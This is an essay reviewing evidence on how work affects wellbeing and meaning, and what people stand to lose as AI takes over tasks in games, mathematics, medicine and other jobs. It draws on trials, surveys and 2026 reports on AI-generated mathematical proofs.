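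The recipients' wellbeing rose in the first year. By the second year most of the gain had gone, and by the end of the third they were, if anything, slightly worse off than the comparison group. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments also reduced stress only briefly, and that mental health was no better after the first year.

In *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vivalt suggests that people got used to the money, but says the cause could be "plenty of other things". The trial began during the pandemic, when extra cash may have been especially welcome. Incomes then rose in both groups, so the payments mattered less. Some recipients may also have regretted leaving a job. Almost everyone who left one expected to find another acceptable job within six months, but only about a third did.

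The trial can't confirm that last explanation, though it fits the view that people need work. Only about four in a hundred recipients were out of work because of the payments. If stopping work lowered the wellbeing of each of them by half a standard deviation, about twice the camp job's effect on depression, the average for all recipients would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is far too little to detect. The lottery studies have the same problem, since even fewer people in them stopped working. Those who did stop had also chosen to, so they were probably the people with the least to lose from stopping.

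### Unemployed or retired

If people suffer from being out of work even when their income holds up, part of the reason may be that others expect them to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) tested this in *Changing Identity*, using a German survey that interviews the same people every year. Unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job had no comparable gain.

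Retirement mainly changed the category these unemployed people belonged to. A healthy man of 60 without a job may feel that he is failing to do his part, but nobody expects a pensioner to work. Some of the gain may also come from having a pension, which is more secure than unemployment benefit, and from no longer having to apply for jobs. Still, if much of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a norm, a society in which hardly anybody worked might spare people that part of it. This fits Susskind's doubt that work and meaning must always go together.

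But the camp suggests that such a norm can persist after the jobs are gone. Hardly anyone there worked, so a man without a job was like most of his neighbours, yet the men still seem to have felt the lack of one. About three quarters of the participants had worked in Myanmar, and they had apparently kept their old expectations through two years in which almost nobody could meet them. If AI took most jobs, people might go on feeling ashamed of being out of work long after there was any reason to.

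Activity seems to matter as well as the label. The refugees with jobs kept the same job for all eight weeks, but their working days varied, and their wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day that had passed since they last worked. The Germans felt better when only their status changed, so a change of attitude would make up for part of what people lose, but not all of it.

### How much work is enough

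People may need only a little work to get most of its mental health benefit. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) used a survey that followed more than 70,000 people in Britain between 2009 and 2018. When people without paid work took a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of poor mental health fell by about 30 percent on average. Working longer than that brought no clear improvement.

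The camp job took about seven and a half hours a week, so the two studies are consistent. If they are right, people need less work than the three-hour shifts, or fifteen-hour week, that Keynes proposed.

Working one day a week gives people some colleagues, somewhere to be each week, and an answer when strangers ask what they do, but it is too little to fill their time or make them very good at anything. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from having a place among other people rather than from the work itself. A fairly small amount of useful work could also benefit many people if governments spread it through shorter hours or guaranteed jobs.

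This result calls for caution because people were not randomly assigned to jobs, and some may have started working because they already felt better. People who work one day a week may also be unusual, since few can live on the pay and many presumably have a partner who earns more. They might not do as well if nobody could get more than one day of work a week.

A mental health questionnaire also doesn't measure some of the goods that philosophers care about. A surgeon who goes from five days a week to one may be no more depressed, but she will get less practice and will probably become a worse surgeon. She might keep her colleagues and her standing but lose much of the achievement.

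### When everyone stops at once

The Swedish winners and the American recipients worked less while nearly everyone around them kept working. The refugees worked while most of their neighbours stayed idle, since only five people in each block took part in the trial. AI could take work away from most people at once, and adding up the effects on individuals would not predict the result.

The loss might be smaller in some ways if many people stopped working at once. A man who gives up his job at 40 is free on weekdays, but his friends are at work. If they were free too, they could go fishing together, and none of them would need to explain why he doesn't work. People might also set up new clubs and projects once enough of them had time to take part.

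In other ways it might be larger. A Swedish nurse who won a prize and left her ward knew that it still needed nurses and that she could go back. If machines did the nursing better, she would lose what Lederman calls service, and she could not get it back by changing her mind. The American recipients knew from the start that their payments would stop, and they were more likely than the comparison group to be looking for a job. In July 2026 the trial's researchers updated its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, to include a plan for studying what happened after the payments ended. That study may show how easily people return to work, but only in an economy that still has jobs for them.

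Hussam and colleagues cite a classic study of Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its industry in the depression of the 1930s. One woman there said she wanted her factory job back, and not only for the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". But the town had lost its wages along with its work. The Rohingya camps also have very little work, and people there live on rations instead of wages. When the trial began, 78 percent of the participants showed signs of depression, but they had also fled an army that was burning their villages.

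## What happened where machines already do better

People in the camps and in Marienthal lost their work because of war and depression, so neither place shows much about what people do when a machine becomes better than they are. That has already happened in some fields. Machines have beaten the best chess and Go players for years, and in 2026 they began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Doctors and programmers now share part of their work with machines, so researchers can check whether these workers lose skill. The oldest case is the pilgrimage to Santiago de Compostela, because no one has needed to cross Spain on foot for a long time.

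### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any grandmaster. People still play chess, enter tournaments and follow the world championship. Go reached the same point in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and people still play it professionally.

Neither game depended on people making the best possible moves. A match is meant to show which of two people plays better, and the existence of a stronger machine doesn't change that. Professional players earn their money from prizes, sponsors and pupils, and none of it was ever payment for good moves for their own sake. Anyone who wanted the best moves could watch two programs play each other, but few people care to. Suits described golf as a game whose rules forbid more efficient ways of reaching its goal, and in these games a machine is another such way for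 the rules to forbid.

A contest between people can survive machines that play better only if the players can keep the machines out or trust each other not to use them. An arbiter in a tournament hall can search the players for phones, but someone playing a stranger online has to trust that the stranger isn't copying moves from a program.

When Lee retired in 2019, he was troubled by no longer being the best, a loss very few people could ever suffer. He had also drawn a more hopeful lesson from AlphaGo, which he said had made him realise that he "must study Go more" (quoted in Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*).

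Other professionals did study, and their play seems to have improved as a result. Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to simulate 10,000 ways the game could go. They then compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other strong programs came out.

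Players also became more adventurous after AlphaGo, making their first novel move earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it produced a sequence that no earlier game in their data contained. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index, and the gap then shrank to about 0.09 points.

The players' improvement seems to go beyond memorising the machine's openings. About 60 percent of their moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line, a situation they could hardly have rehearsed.

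The study has no comparison group, so something else could have raised standards in those two years, though no other cause is obvious. It covers only professionals and the first 60 moves of each game. Still, these professionals had to play without help, so the improvement was in their own skill.

Go players probably benefited from seeing more than the machine's answers. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, found that people seemed to make better decisions when they could observe the AI's reasoning. Professionals can use a program to study why a move was bad, but they have to find their own moves in competition, and few other jobs force people to practise without the machine.

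### Mathematics after October 2026

Mathematicians compete to prove theorems first, but mathematics is a harder test than chess because engineers and other mathematicians want to use those theorems, and a proof is just as valid if a machine found it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model, organised into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at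 $100 to $1,000 per result.

One result was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on a mathematics blog, that he had thought the result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find that two of the solutions, to seemingly unrelated problems, both used a favourite trick of his and two papers that grew out of it.

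The Riemann hypothesis itself was proved the following month. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the AI model Claude for about six weeks to prove a more general statement that implies it. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. When the news came out, nobody yet understood why the argument worked. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere started writing a version that people could read.

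Mathematics now has results that are certainly true but that no one has fully understood. This never happens in chess, where nobody is waiting to use the moves. In mathematics, the wishes of the people who do the work also begin to differ from the interests of those who use it.

### What young mathematicians say they would lose

Three graduate students at MIT asked other early-career mathematicians how they felt about AI in their field. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85 percent were graduate students, and the rest were postdocs, researchers on short contracts after a doctorate. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release.

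Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that only 9 percent had become more likely to stay, and that about 77 percent felt less motivated to do research, while 10 percent felt more motivated. Of those who used AI for research, 55 percent disliked using it and 31 percent liked it. Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 people said very unhappy and six said very happy.

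People often use AI anyway. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 54 percent of those who described their use had used AI to prove particular results, and 13 percent to generate whole proofs. Of those with a subscription, 62 percent paid for it themselves. One respondent would have preferred never to use AI but felt pressure to keep up with colleagues who did. That person would happily have followed a field-wide rule limiting AI.

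The survey can't show how mathematicians in general feel. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check, and people who were upset about AI probably had more reason to answer. The question about staying in mathematics also didn't mention AI as the cause, and young researchers' plans can change quickly for unrelated reasons. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 young US biomedical scientists after big changes to science funding in early 2025, and found that the share who thought they would stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than it had been six months before. But in answer to another question in the mathematics survey, 81 percent said they had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only 8 percent had decided to.

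One question was about "proof digestion", Brandenberger and colleagues' term for everything between checking that a proof is valid and a community deeply understanding it, such as giving talks and writing surveys and textbooks. Established mathematicians often suggest this as the human job of the future, but according to DeepTech, more than half of the respondents would leave if it became their main creative task.

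This is surprising, because when the same people said what they liked about mathematics, they most often named understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. Solving problems came third. If they mainly want to understand, they should be pleased with a machine that supplies thousands of new things to understand.

One respondent explained that understanding comes from the search. An AI's proof is like a bridge between two peaks. You can walk across and test every plank, but you don't know why the bridge had to go there because you never explored the valley. Another respondent had published a couple of papers that were mostly write-ups of AI proofs, and thought the results were nice and good for a CV, but wasn't proud of them. Both answers fit the experiments in which people felt less ownership of work that AI had shaped. They also weaken the earlier suggestion that explaining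 a machine's proof can replace finding one, because even though explaining may well be an achievement, many of the people who would have to do it don't want that achievement.

Some people care only about learning the answer. "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine," one wrote. Another expected mathematics to attract people more interested in its social side. If that is right, the new people could be happy in the profession, but that wouldn't help those who had already spent ten years training for the work as it used to be.

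AI has also damaged trust between colleagues. One research group had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way, with little AI. They described it to a visiting graduate student, who then sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Other researchers now avoid mentioning open problems in their papers, in case someone gives them to an AI. The group wanted a rule like the ban on engines in chess, but it could not enforce one on outsiders, and it would have been odd to ask everyone else not to find out whether a statement was true.

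### What mathematicians say their work is for

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. A famous problem was useful because whoever solved it had usually found a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. The medallists fear that companies could destroy a source of new ideas if they produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them.

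A sceptic could say that mathematicians discovered this principle rather late. Until the end of August, the profession still hired and promoted people mainly according to who had proved a theorem first, the German mathematician Moritz Kassmann said in an interview reported by DeepTech. But rewarding proofs could make sense when only someone who understood a problem could solve it, because a proof was then good evidence of understanding. Now that a machine can prove theorems on request, a proof is bad evidence of understanding, even though understanding is as valuable as before.

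In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. What counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He is right that a community can understand something that no member understands alone. But people wrote those pages, and each part had at least one author who could explain it, which may not be true of a 17-million-line proof.

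Mathematicians who agree on the aim can still disagree about why anyone should pay for it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a practical reason in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026). He says that if the relevant people understood the ideas behind all 372 results, they could use those ideas to do new things, some of them useful. He admits that this reason disappears for anyone who is happy to have AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

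Tarik Aougab takes a firmer position in *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab 2026). He holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so a machine producing truths that nobody studies wouldn't be doing mathematics. The definition is attractive, but a funding agency that wants theorems can accept it and still buy the machine's output without calling it mathematics.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, try to answer the agency. They say mathematics discovers truths, belongs to human culture, supplies tools and trains minds, and that people will remain necessary for the cultural part even if they take a secondary role in discovery. Their more concrete reasons for expecting jobs to last are that universities change slowly, students want human teachers, and some donations can be spent only on academic mathematics. These are good reasons to expect that mathematicians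 will be employed for some time, though they support teaching posts better than research posts. Etingof and Gerovitch also want universities to judge candidates by talks, oral examinations and long conversations as well as by papers, which would help distinguish a deep thinker from someone who typed one prompt.

Researchers with the least job security are the most exposed. Matt Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker 2026), calls AI a fantastic tool for him at this stage in his career. A respondent to the MIT survey imagined a university choosing between spending $2,000 on AI for a professor and $40,000 a year on a postdoc. The professor could keep doing mathematics either way. In October the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme to fund workshops, checks of AI-assisted results and access to models, but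 one commenter on Tao's blog estimated that the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

Some mathematicians have always said they do mathematics for pleasure. Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026) reports that Pierre Deligne, one of the 25 medallists, chose the career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Mathematicians can still play now that AI can do mathematics, but AI threatens their living because the public paid them partly to get the theorems. Chess players didn't face this threat because the public never paid them to produce anything like theorems.

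### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The Go players had a reason to practise without the machine, but a doctor who has AI available all day may not. Colonoscopy has become the main test of whether this matters. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel, looking for growths that could turn into cancer, and an AI system can analyse the same video and mark suspicious spots.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the most common kind of growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The likely range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

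The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to get noticeably worse at their job.

A trial in Norway is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a slightly different measure.

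| Share of examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did not improve with AI, nor did they get clearly worse after it was turned off. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using it. Their detection rate seemed to stay higher afterward, but that gain vanished when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and other factors. So the AI helped these doctors, but they learned nothing lasting from it, which is the opposite of what happened in Go. The most likely reason is that a system that points at a polyp gives a doctor little to study, and doctors, unlike Go players, have no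 upcoming match to prepare for.

The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish result, because it had few doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase. All the doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it can't show what happens to someone who has AI from the first day. Together, the two studies make deskilling a reasonable but unconfirmed worry.

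Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. Suppose AI helps doctors find growths in five more patients out of every 100 when it is on, but doctors who rely on it find them in six fewer when it is off, as happened in Poland. A hospital that used AI for 95 percent of examinations would find growths in about 4.5 more patients per 100 than before. If the system were available only half the time, the hospital would do slightly worse than before. Deskilling therefore matters most where machines are unreliable or where somebody has to check them. However, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that although AI consistently raises detection in trials, especially of very small growths, nobody yet knows whether this prevents deaths from cancer.

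The other half of the problem is that people may never acquire a skill in the first place. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing on the site stops people from using AI. Yao then looked at which users qualified for two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that people who used AI to support their practice qualified and people who used it to replace practice didn't, even though both groups could look equally good online. Yao didn't assign people to use AI in either way, so the stronger programmers may just have been the ones who liked practising.

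Working programmers are more cheerful about AI. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asking what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, and 37 percent described work that had been beyond their reach. Many said they had learned new skills. A developer who says she has learned a language with AI's help may be able to write it only with that help, but this may not bother her if her employer never takes the AI away.

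Nobody is likely to know for some time how a whole generation is doing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that data on AI use at work mostly show people using skills they already had. Experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. A company could report rising output for years while its recruits learned very little, and notice only when its older staff retired.

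### Walking to Santiago

In the Middle Ages, people walked to Santiago de Compostela, in north-western Spain, to visit the cathedral said to hold the remains of St James. Many presumably valued the hardship as a penance, but most had no faster way to get there. Pilgrims can now fly, but many still walk, so they must value the walk as more than a way of getting there.

The cathedral's Pilgrim's Reception Office counts the people who collect a certificate for completing the pilgrimage. It counted 55,004 in 2000 and 499,242 in 2024 (Catholic Herald, 2025), then a record of about 531,000 in 2025 (CaminoWays, *Camino de Santiago Statistics 2025*; Pilgrimaps). By early October 2026, it had issued another 500,000 certificates (Viaje Camino de Santiago, *2026's 500,000th pilgrim*, 2026). These counts leave out anyone who walks without asking for a certificate.

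Much of the practice has survived, including the routes, the destination and the walking, but many pilgrims now walk a shorter distance. A pilgrim on foot has traditionally had to cover at least 100 kilometres to earn the certificate, and American Pilgrims' *Statistics for the Camino de Santiago (2025 Edition)* shows that 31 percent of those who got one in 2025 started at Sarria, a town just beyond that limit. The 500,000th pilgrim of 2026 was a Mexican woman who had walked from there with her family. They must have used modern transport for nearly the whole journey from Mexico and walked only the last few days. The certificate's rule makes this possible by setting how much of the old difficulty pilgrims have to take on. A mathematics department that wanted to preserve unaided proof might similarly require it for part of a degree.

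*El Camino de Santiago* (Santos Solla 2006) dates the pilgrimage's revival from the 1980s and connects it with the regional government's strategy for making Galicia stand out to tourists, especially from the holy year of 1993. People no longer need to make the journey on foot, but the walkers pay for beds and meals, so the region has a reason to look after the paths.

Walking is also unusually easy to revive because almost everyone learns it as a small child. A route can stand nearly empty for generations and fill up again as soon as people want to walk it. Research mathematics takes years to learn, mostly from people who already know how to do it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who attended a summit at OpenAI's offices in August 2026, told a reporter that he saw a chance of human expertise in the subject being "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The proofs would still exist,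 and machines could explain them, but a later generation that wanted to take up mathematics again as freely as people now walk to Santiago might have no human teachers.

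## Surveys of what people want to keep

A pilgrim who walks to Santiago shows that they find the journey worth the trouble. Few people can make such a clear choice about their work, because they need the wage and an employer decides how the work gets done. Researchers have therefore asked workers which tasks they would give to a machine and how much money would persuade them to leave their jobs, and have asked members of the public which occupations AI should stay out of.

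### Tasks that workers would hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 computer tasks that people do at least once a month, taken from the Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview. For each task they knew, they then considered whether they enjoyed it and whether losing it might lead to losing their job before they rated it. The main question was how much they wanted an AI system to do the task for them if it could do the whole task, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

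The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the tasks. Only about 7 percent averaged 4 or more, and only 6 percent averaged 2 or less. In 69 percent of the answers that favoured automation, workers said it would free their time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was modest (−0.28), so many would still give up a task they like.

The 46.1 percent figure leaves out tasks that workers would "moderately" like to hand over, which is a 3 on this scale. It also gives every task equal weight, so a form that takes ten minutes a month counts as much as work that fills every morning. A typical task had only about eight ratings at most.

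People in arts, design and media were much more reluctant, and only 17.1 percent of their tasks averaged above 3. One of them wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation."

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do each task. Putting the two sets of ratings together gives four zones:

| | Workers want to hand it over | Workers don't want to |
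|---|---|---|
| AI can do it | "Green light" | "Red light" |
| AI can't do it yet | "R&D opportunity" | "Low priority" |

Investors don't seem to base their choices on what workers want automated. When Shao and colleagues matched the tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor, 41 percent of the matches were in the two zones where workers had little desire for automation.

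The table will go out of date as AI improves. When AI learns to do a task, the task moves to the top row, and a low-priority task becomes a red-light task if workers still don't want it automated. This can happen fast. In early 2025, the experts named mathematicians and aerospace engineers as the only two occupations where AI mostly couldn't function without continuous human involvement. By November 2026, OpenAI's model had solved more than 200 research problems, and a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

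For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers also seemed to want a bigger part in the work than the experts thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership with the AI, and only editors mostly chose the highest level of human involvement. But workers were asked how much collaboration the task would *need* to be done effectively, so an editor who gives the top answer may love editing, or may just think that AI is bad at it. If editors think AI is bad at it, the gap between workers and experts is partly a disagreement about how good AI is, and better AI could close it.

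### Pointless tasks and enjoyable ones

The anthropologist David Graeber wrote about "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them consider worthless. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues applied the idea to individual tasks in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026). They had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations on five statements, including "The task feels pointless" and "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". One nurse found ordering and interpreting tests highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful.

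Workers wanted to automate tasks that felt pointless. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, the wish to automate it rose by 0.39 points on Shao and colleagues' five-point scale. Workers also thought such tasks needed less of their involvement, and they wanted an AI that would do them quickly and simply, without much explanation.

It is unsurprising that people want to be rid of pointless work. The nurse's answers are more useful because they show that one job can contain both kinds of task, so a decision about a whole occupation will often be too crude. A task can also feel pointless but still be needed. Processing loan applications scored high for pointlessness, but mortgage applicants need it done, and the next nurse on the ward relies on the vital signs. Ghia and colleagues accept this, and recommend automating such tasks where AI is reliable instead of dropping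 them. This is a good recommendation because a loan officer who can't feel that her work is needed loses little when a machine takes it over, provided that she still has an income.

Most people would be happy if AI took only the pointless tasks, but Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, suspect that it may be doing closer to the opposite. They used answers from the same 202 workers about the same 171 tasks, so the two papers are not independent. They found that the tasks more exposed to AI had more to do with creativity, happiness and the freedom to decide how to work. The less exposed tasks involved other people's emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection.

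Ranjit and colleagues measure exposure with an index that matches AI patents to descriptions of tasks. They call a task exposed if it is in the top quarter. This means that current or near-future AI could plausibly do the task or speed it up a lot, not that any employer has used AI for it or that the worker would lose it.

The comparison covers 3,179 exposed tasks and 2,349 less exposed ones, far more than 202 people could rate. Most of the ratings came from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that Ranjit and colleagues told to answer as an expert worker in each occupation. This extended the survey to 10,131 tasks.

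The researchers checked the model's ratings with some care, but the results are only partly reassuring. On tasks that people had rated, adding the model as an extra rater raised a standard measure of agreement by 0.11, from 0.63 to 0.74. When the researchers randomly shuffled the model's ratings across tasks, the measure still rose by 0.08, so most of the improvement came from adding another set of numbers of roughly the right size.

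GPT-4o's ratings differed from a person's by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale. People differed from each other by nearly as much, and random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias does not. The model's training data included many articles about how fulfilling creative work is, so it might give a high happiness score to any task that sounds creative, even if it bores the people who do it. Ranjit and colleagues treated any difference of more than 0.1 points between exposed and unexposed tasks as meaningful, and a slight bias could produce a difference of that size.

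The best check was to repeat the comparison with human ratings alone. Six of the seven differences held up, including those for happiness and freedom, but the difference for creativity did not. So there is some evidence that AI is moving into tasks people enjoy and control, but the claim about creative tasks depends on a language model's estimates of how workers feel.

Shao and colleagues' results point slightly the other way. Workers were a little more willing to hand over tasks that AI can already do (a correlation of 0.17), whereas they should be less willing if AI were best at the tasks people enjoy. The two teams measured AI's abilities differently, one with patents and the other with experts, and both relationships are weak. The most likely explanation is that what AI learns to do has very little to do with what workers like, which would still disappoint anyone who expected machines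 to take over the drudgery first.

### Occupations the public would close to AI

Workers know their own tasks best, but other people also have views on who should do them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, who asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people.

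The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI and 58 percent with the better and cheaper AI. The Poznań University of Economics and Business paper *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports 94 to 96 percent support for AI as an assistant.

Much of the opposition is therefore about quality and price, and it should shrink as AI improves. But the percentages refer to occupations, and each occupation counts equally whether it has a few thousand members or a few million. They don't show that 58 percent of Americans would accept automation or that 58 percent of jobs are open to it.

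Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. Respondents opposed using AI as clergy, childcare workers or therapists even when it was better, faster and cheaper. Allwork.Space (2026), a trade publication, adds artists and funeral services to the list and reports that people had strong moral objections to automating about 12 percent of occupations.

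People resisted automating 42 percent of occupations even under the generous assumptions, so they opposed automating roughly 30 percent without a strong moral objection. Poor performance can't be their reason if they accepted the description of the AI. But they may not have accepted it, since it is hard to picture a machine being better at a job they have only ever seen people do. They may also have been thinking about the workers, who would need another income.

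People have moral objections to automating some jobs that AI is capable of doing, including school psychologist and, more surprisingly, fraud examiner. Perhaps they feel that an accusation of fraud should come from someone who can be held accountable for it. The public would accept automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' jobs, but machines aren't yet capable of doing them.

Asking about whole occupations hides the differences between tasks that the nurse noticed. A childcare worker comforts a crying two-year-old and also fills in attendance records. Parents who find a robot nursery repugnant might welcome software that did the records, and the near-universal support for AI assistants suggests that many would. They probably want a person to keep doing the comforting.

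*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies on four uses of AI. Most participants didn't oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. The paper concludes that people often have a moral reaction first and look for reasons afterwards.

Someone who can't explain why a machine shouldn't conduct her mother's funeral may still be responding to something important, such as a wish to hear the words from a person who has also lost people. But it is easy to tell a researcher that nothing would change your mind, because a survey doesn't make you face the alternatives. A parent who rules out AI childcare in a survey hasn't had to compare it with a long waiting list or giving up her job.

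### What it would take to leave

Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, studied how much money people would need to give up their jobs. *What is Work For?* draws on a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, which the polling organisation More in Common ran in June and July 2026 with Google DeepMind's support. The survey asked those with jobs whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income. The first offer was 60 percent of their salary, and they would keep benefits such as their pension. Each time they refused, the offer rose by ten percentage points, up to 120 percent.

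A slight majority would have left for 80 percent of their salary or less, and about three quarters would have left for full pay or less. One in five refused even 120 percent. Refusal was similarly common across income groups, at 21 percent of people on low incomes, 18 percent of those on middle incomes and 22 percent of those on high incomes. The share was 29 percent in India and between 16 and 18 percent in the other three countries, but the Indian sample came from an online survey and 77 percent of it had a university degree.

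In the model behind the survey, the lowest offer that a person accepts shows what their job is worth to them apart from the pay:

*income needed to leave = salary + value of the job's other benefits − value of what life without the job would offer*

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and would give up work for $35,000 a year. She values the company, purpose and status she gets from her job at $15,000 a year less than what she would gain by leaving, such as free time. A colleague on the same salary who would refuse $60,000 a year must value those benefits at over $10,000 a year more than what he would gain. By this measure, most people value the benefits of their job other than pay less than what they would gain by leaving.

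This seems to conflict with the paper's other main finding, that about three quarters of workers mainly value something other than pay. The way Jacobs grouped the workers partly explains the conflict. About a third of them gave their highest score to two or three kinds of benefit, and Jacobs grouped them by whichever of those benefits was least often rated highest. Someone who rated both pay and purpose as very important could therefore end up in the purpose group. Both findings can also be true of the same person. For example, a teacher may care more about her pupils than about her salary and still want to have her forty working hours a week free.

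People can leave a job without giving up work. The survey also asked what people would do if they were made redundant and had a guaranteed income, and let them choose more than one answer.

| What they value most in their job | Refused even 120% of salary | Would volunteer or care for others | Would look for paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Purpose, learning or contribution | 23% | 57% | 46% |
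| Company | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status | 17% | 45% | 55% |

People who valued status were the most willing to leave their jobs for little money. Among those who accepted an offer, the median person wanted only 60 percent of their salary, and many apparently saw the money as a chance to find something grander. Of those who mainly valued pay, 79 percent chose some form of leisure, but even in that group nearly two in five would return to paid work or start a business.

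Americans gave similar answers in another set of surveys. Pelc's *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* reports three survey experiments with more than 7,500 people on "wage buyouts", which pay workers to stop working. A quarter said they would turn down their full pay for doing nothing, the same share as refused full pay in Jacobs's survey. Surveys with different questions and samples rarely agree this closely, so the figure is probably about right for what people say they would do.

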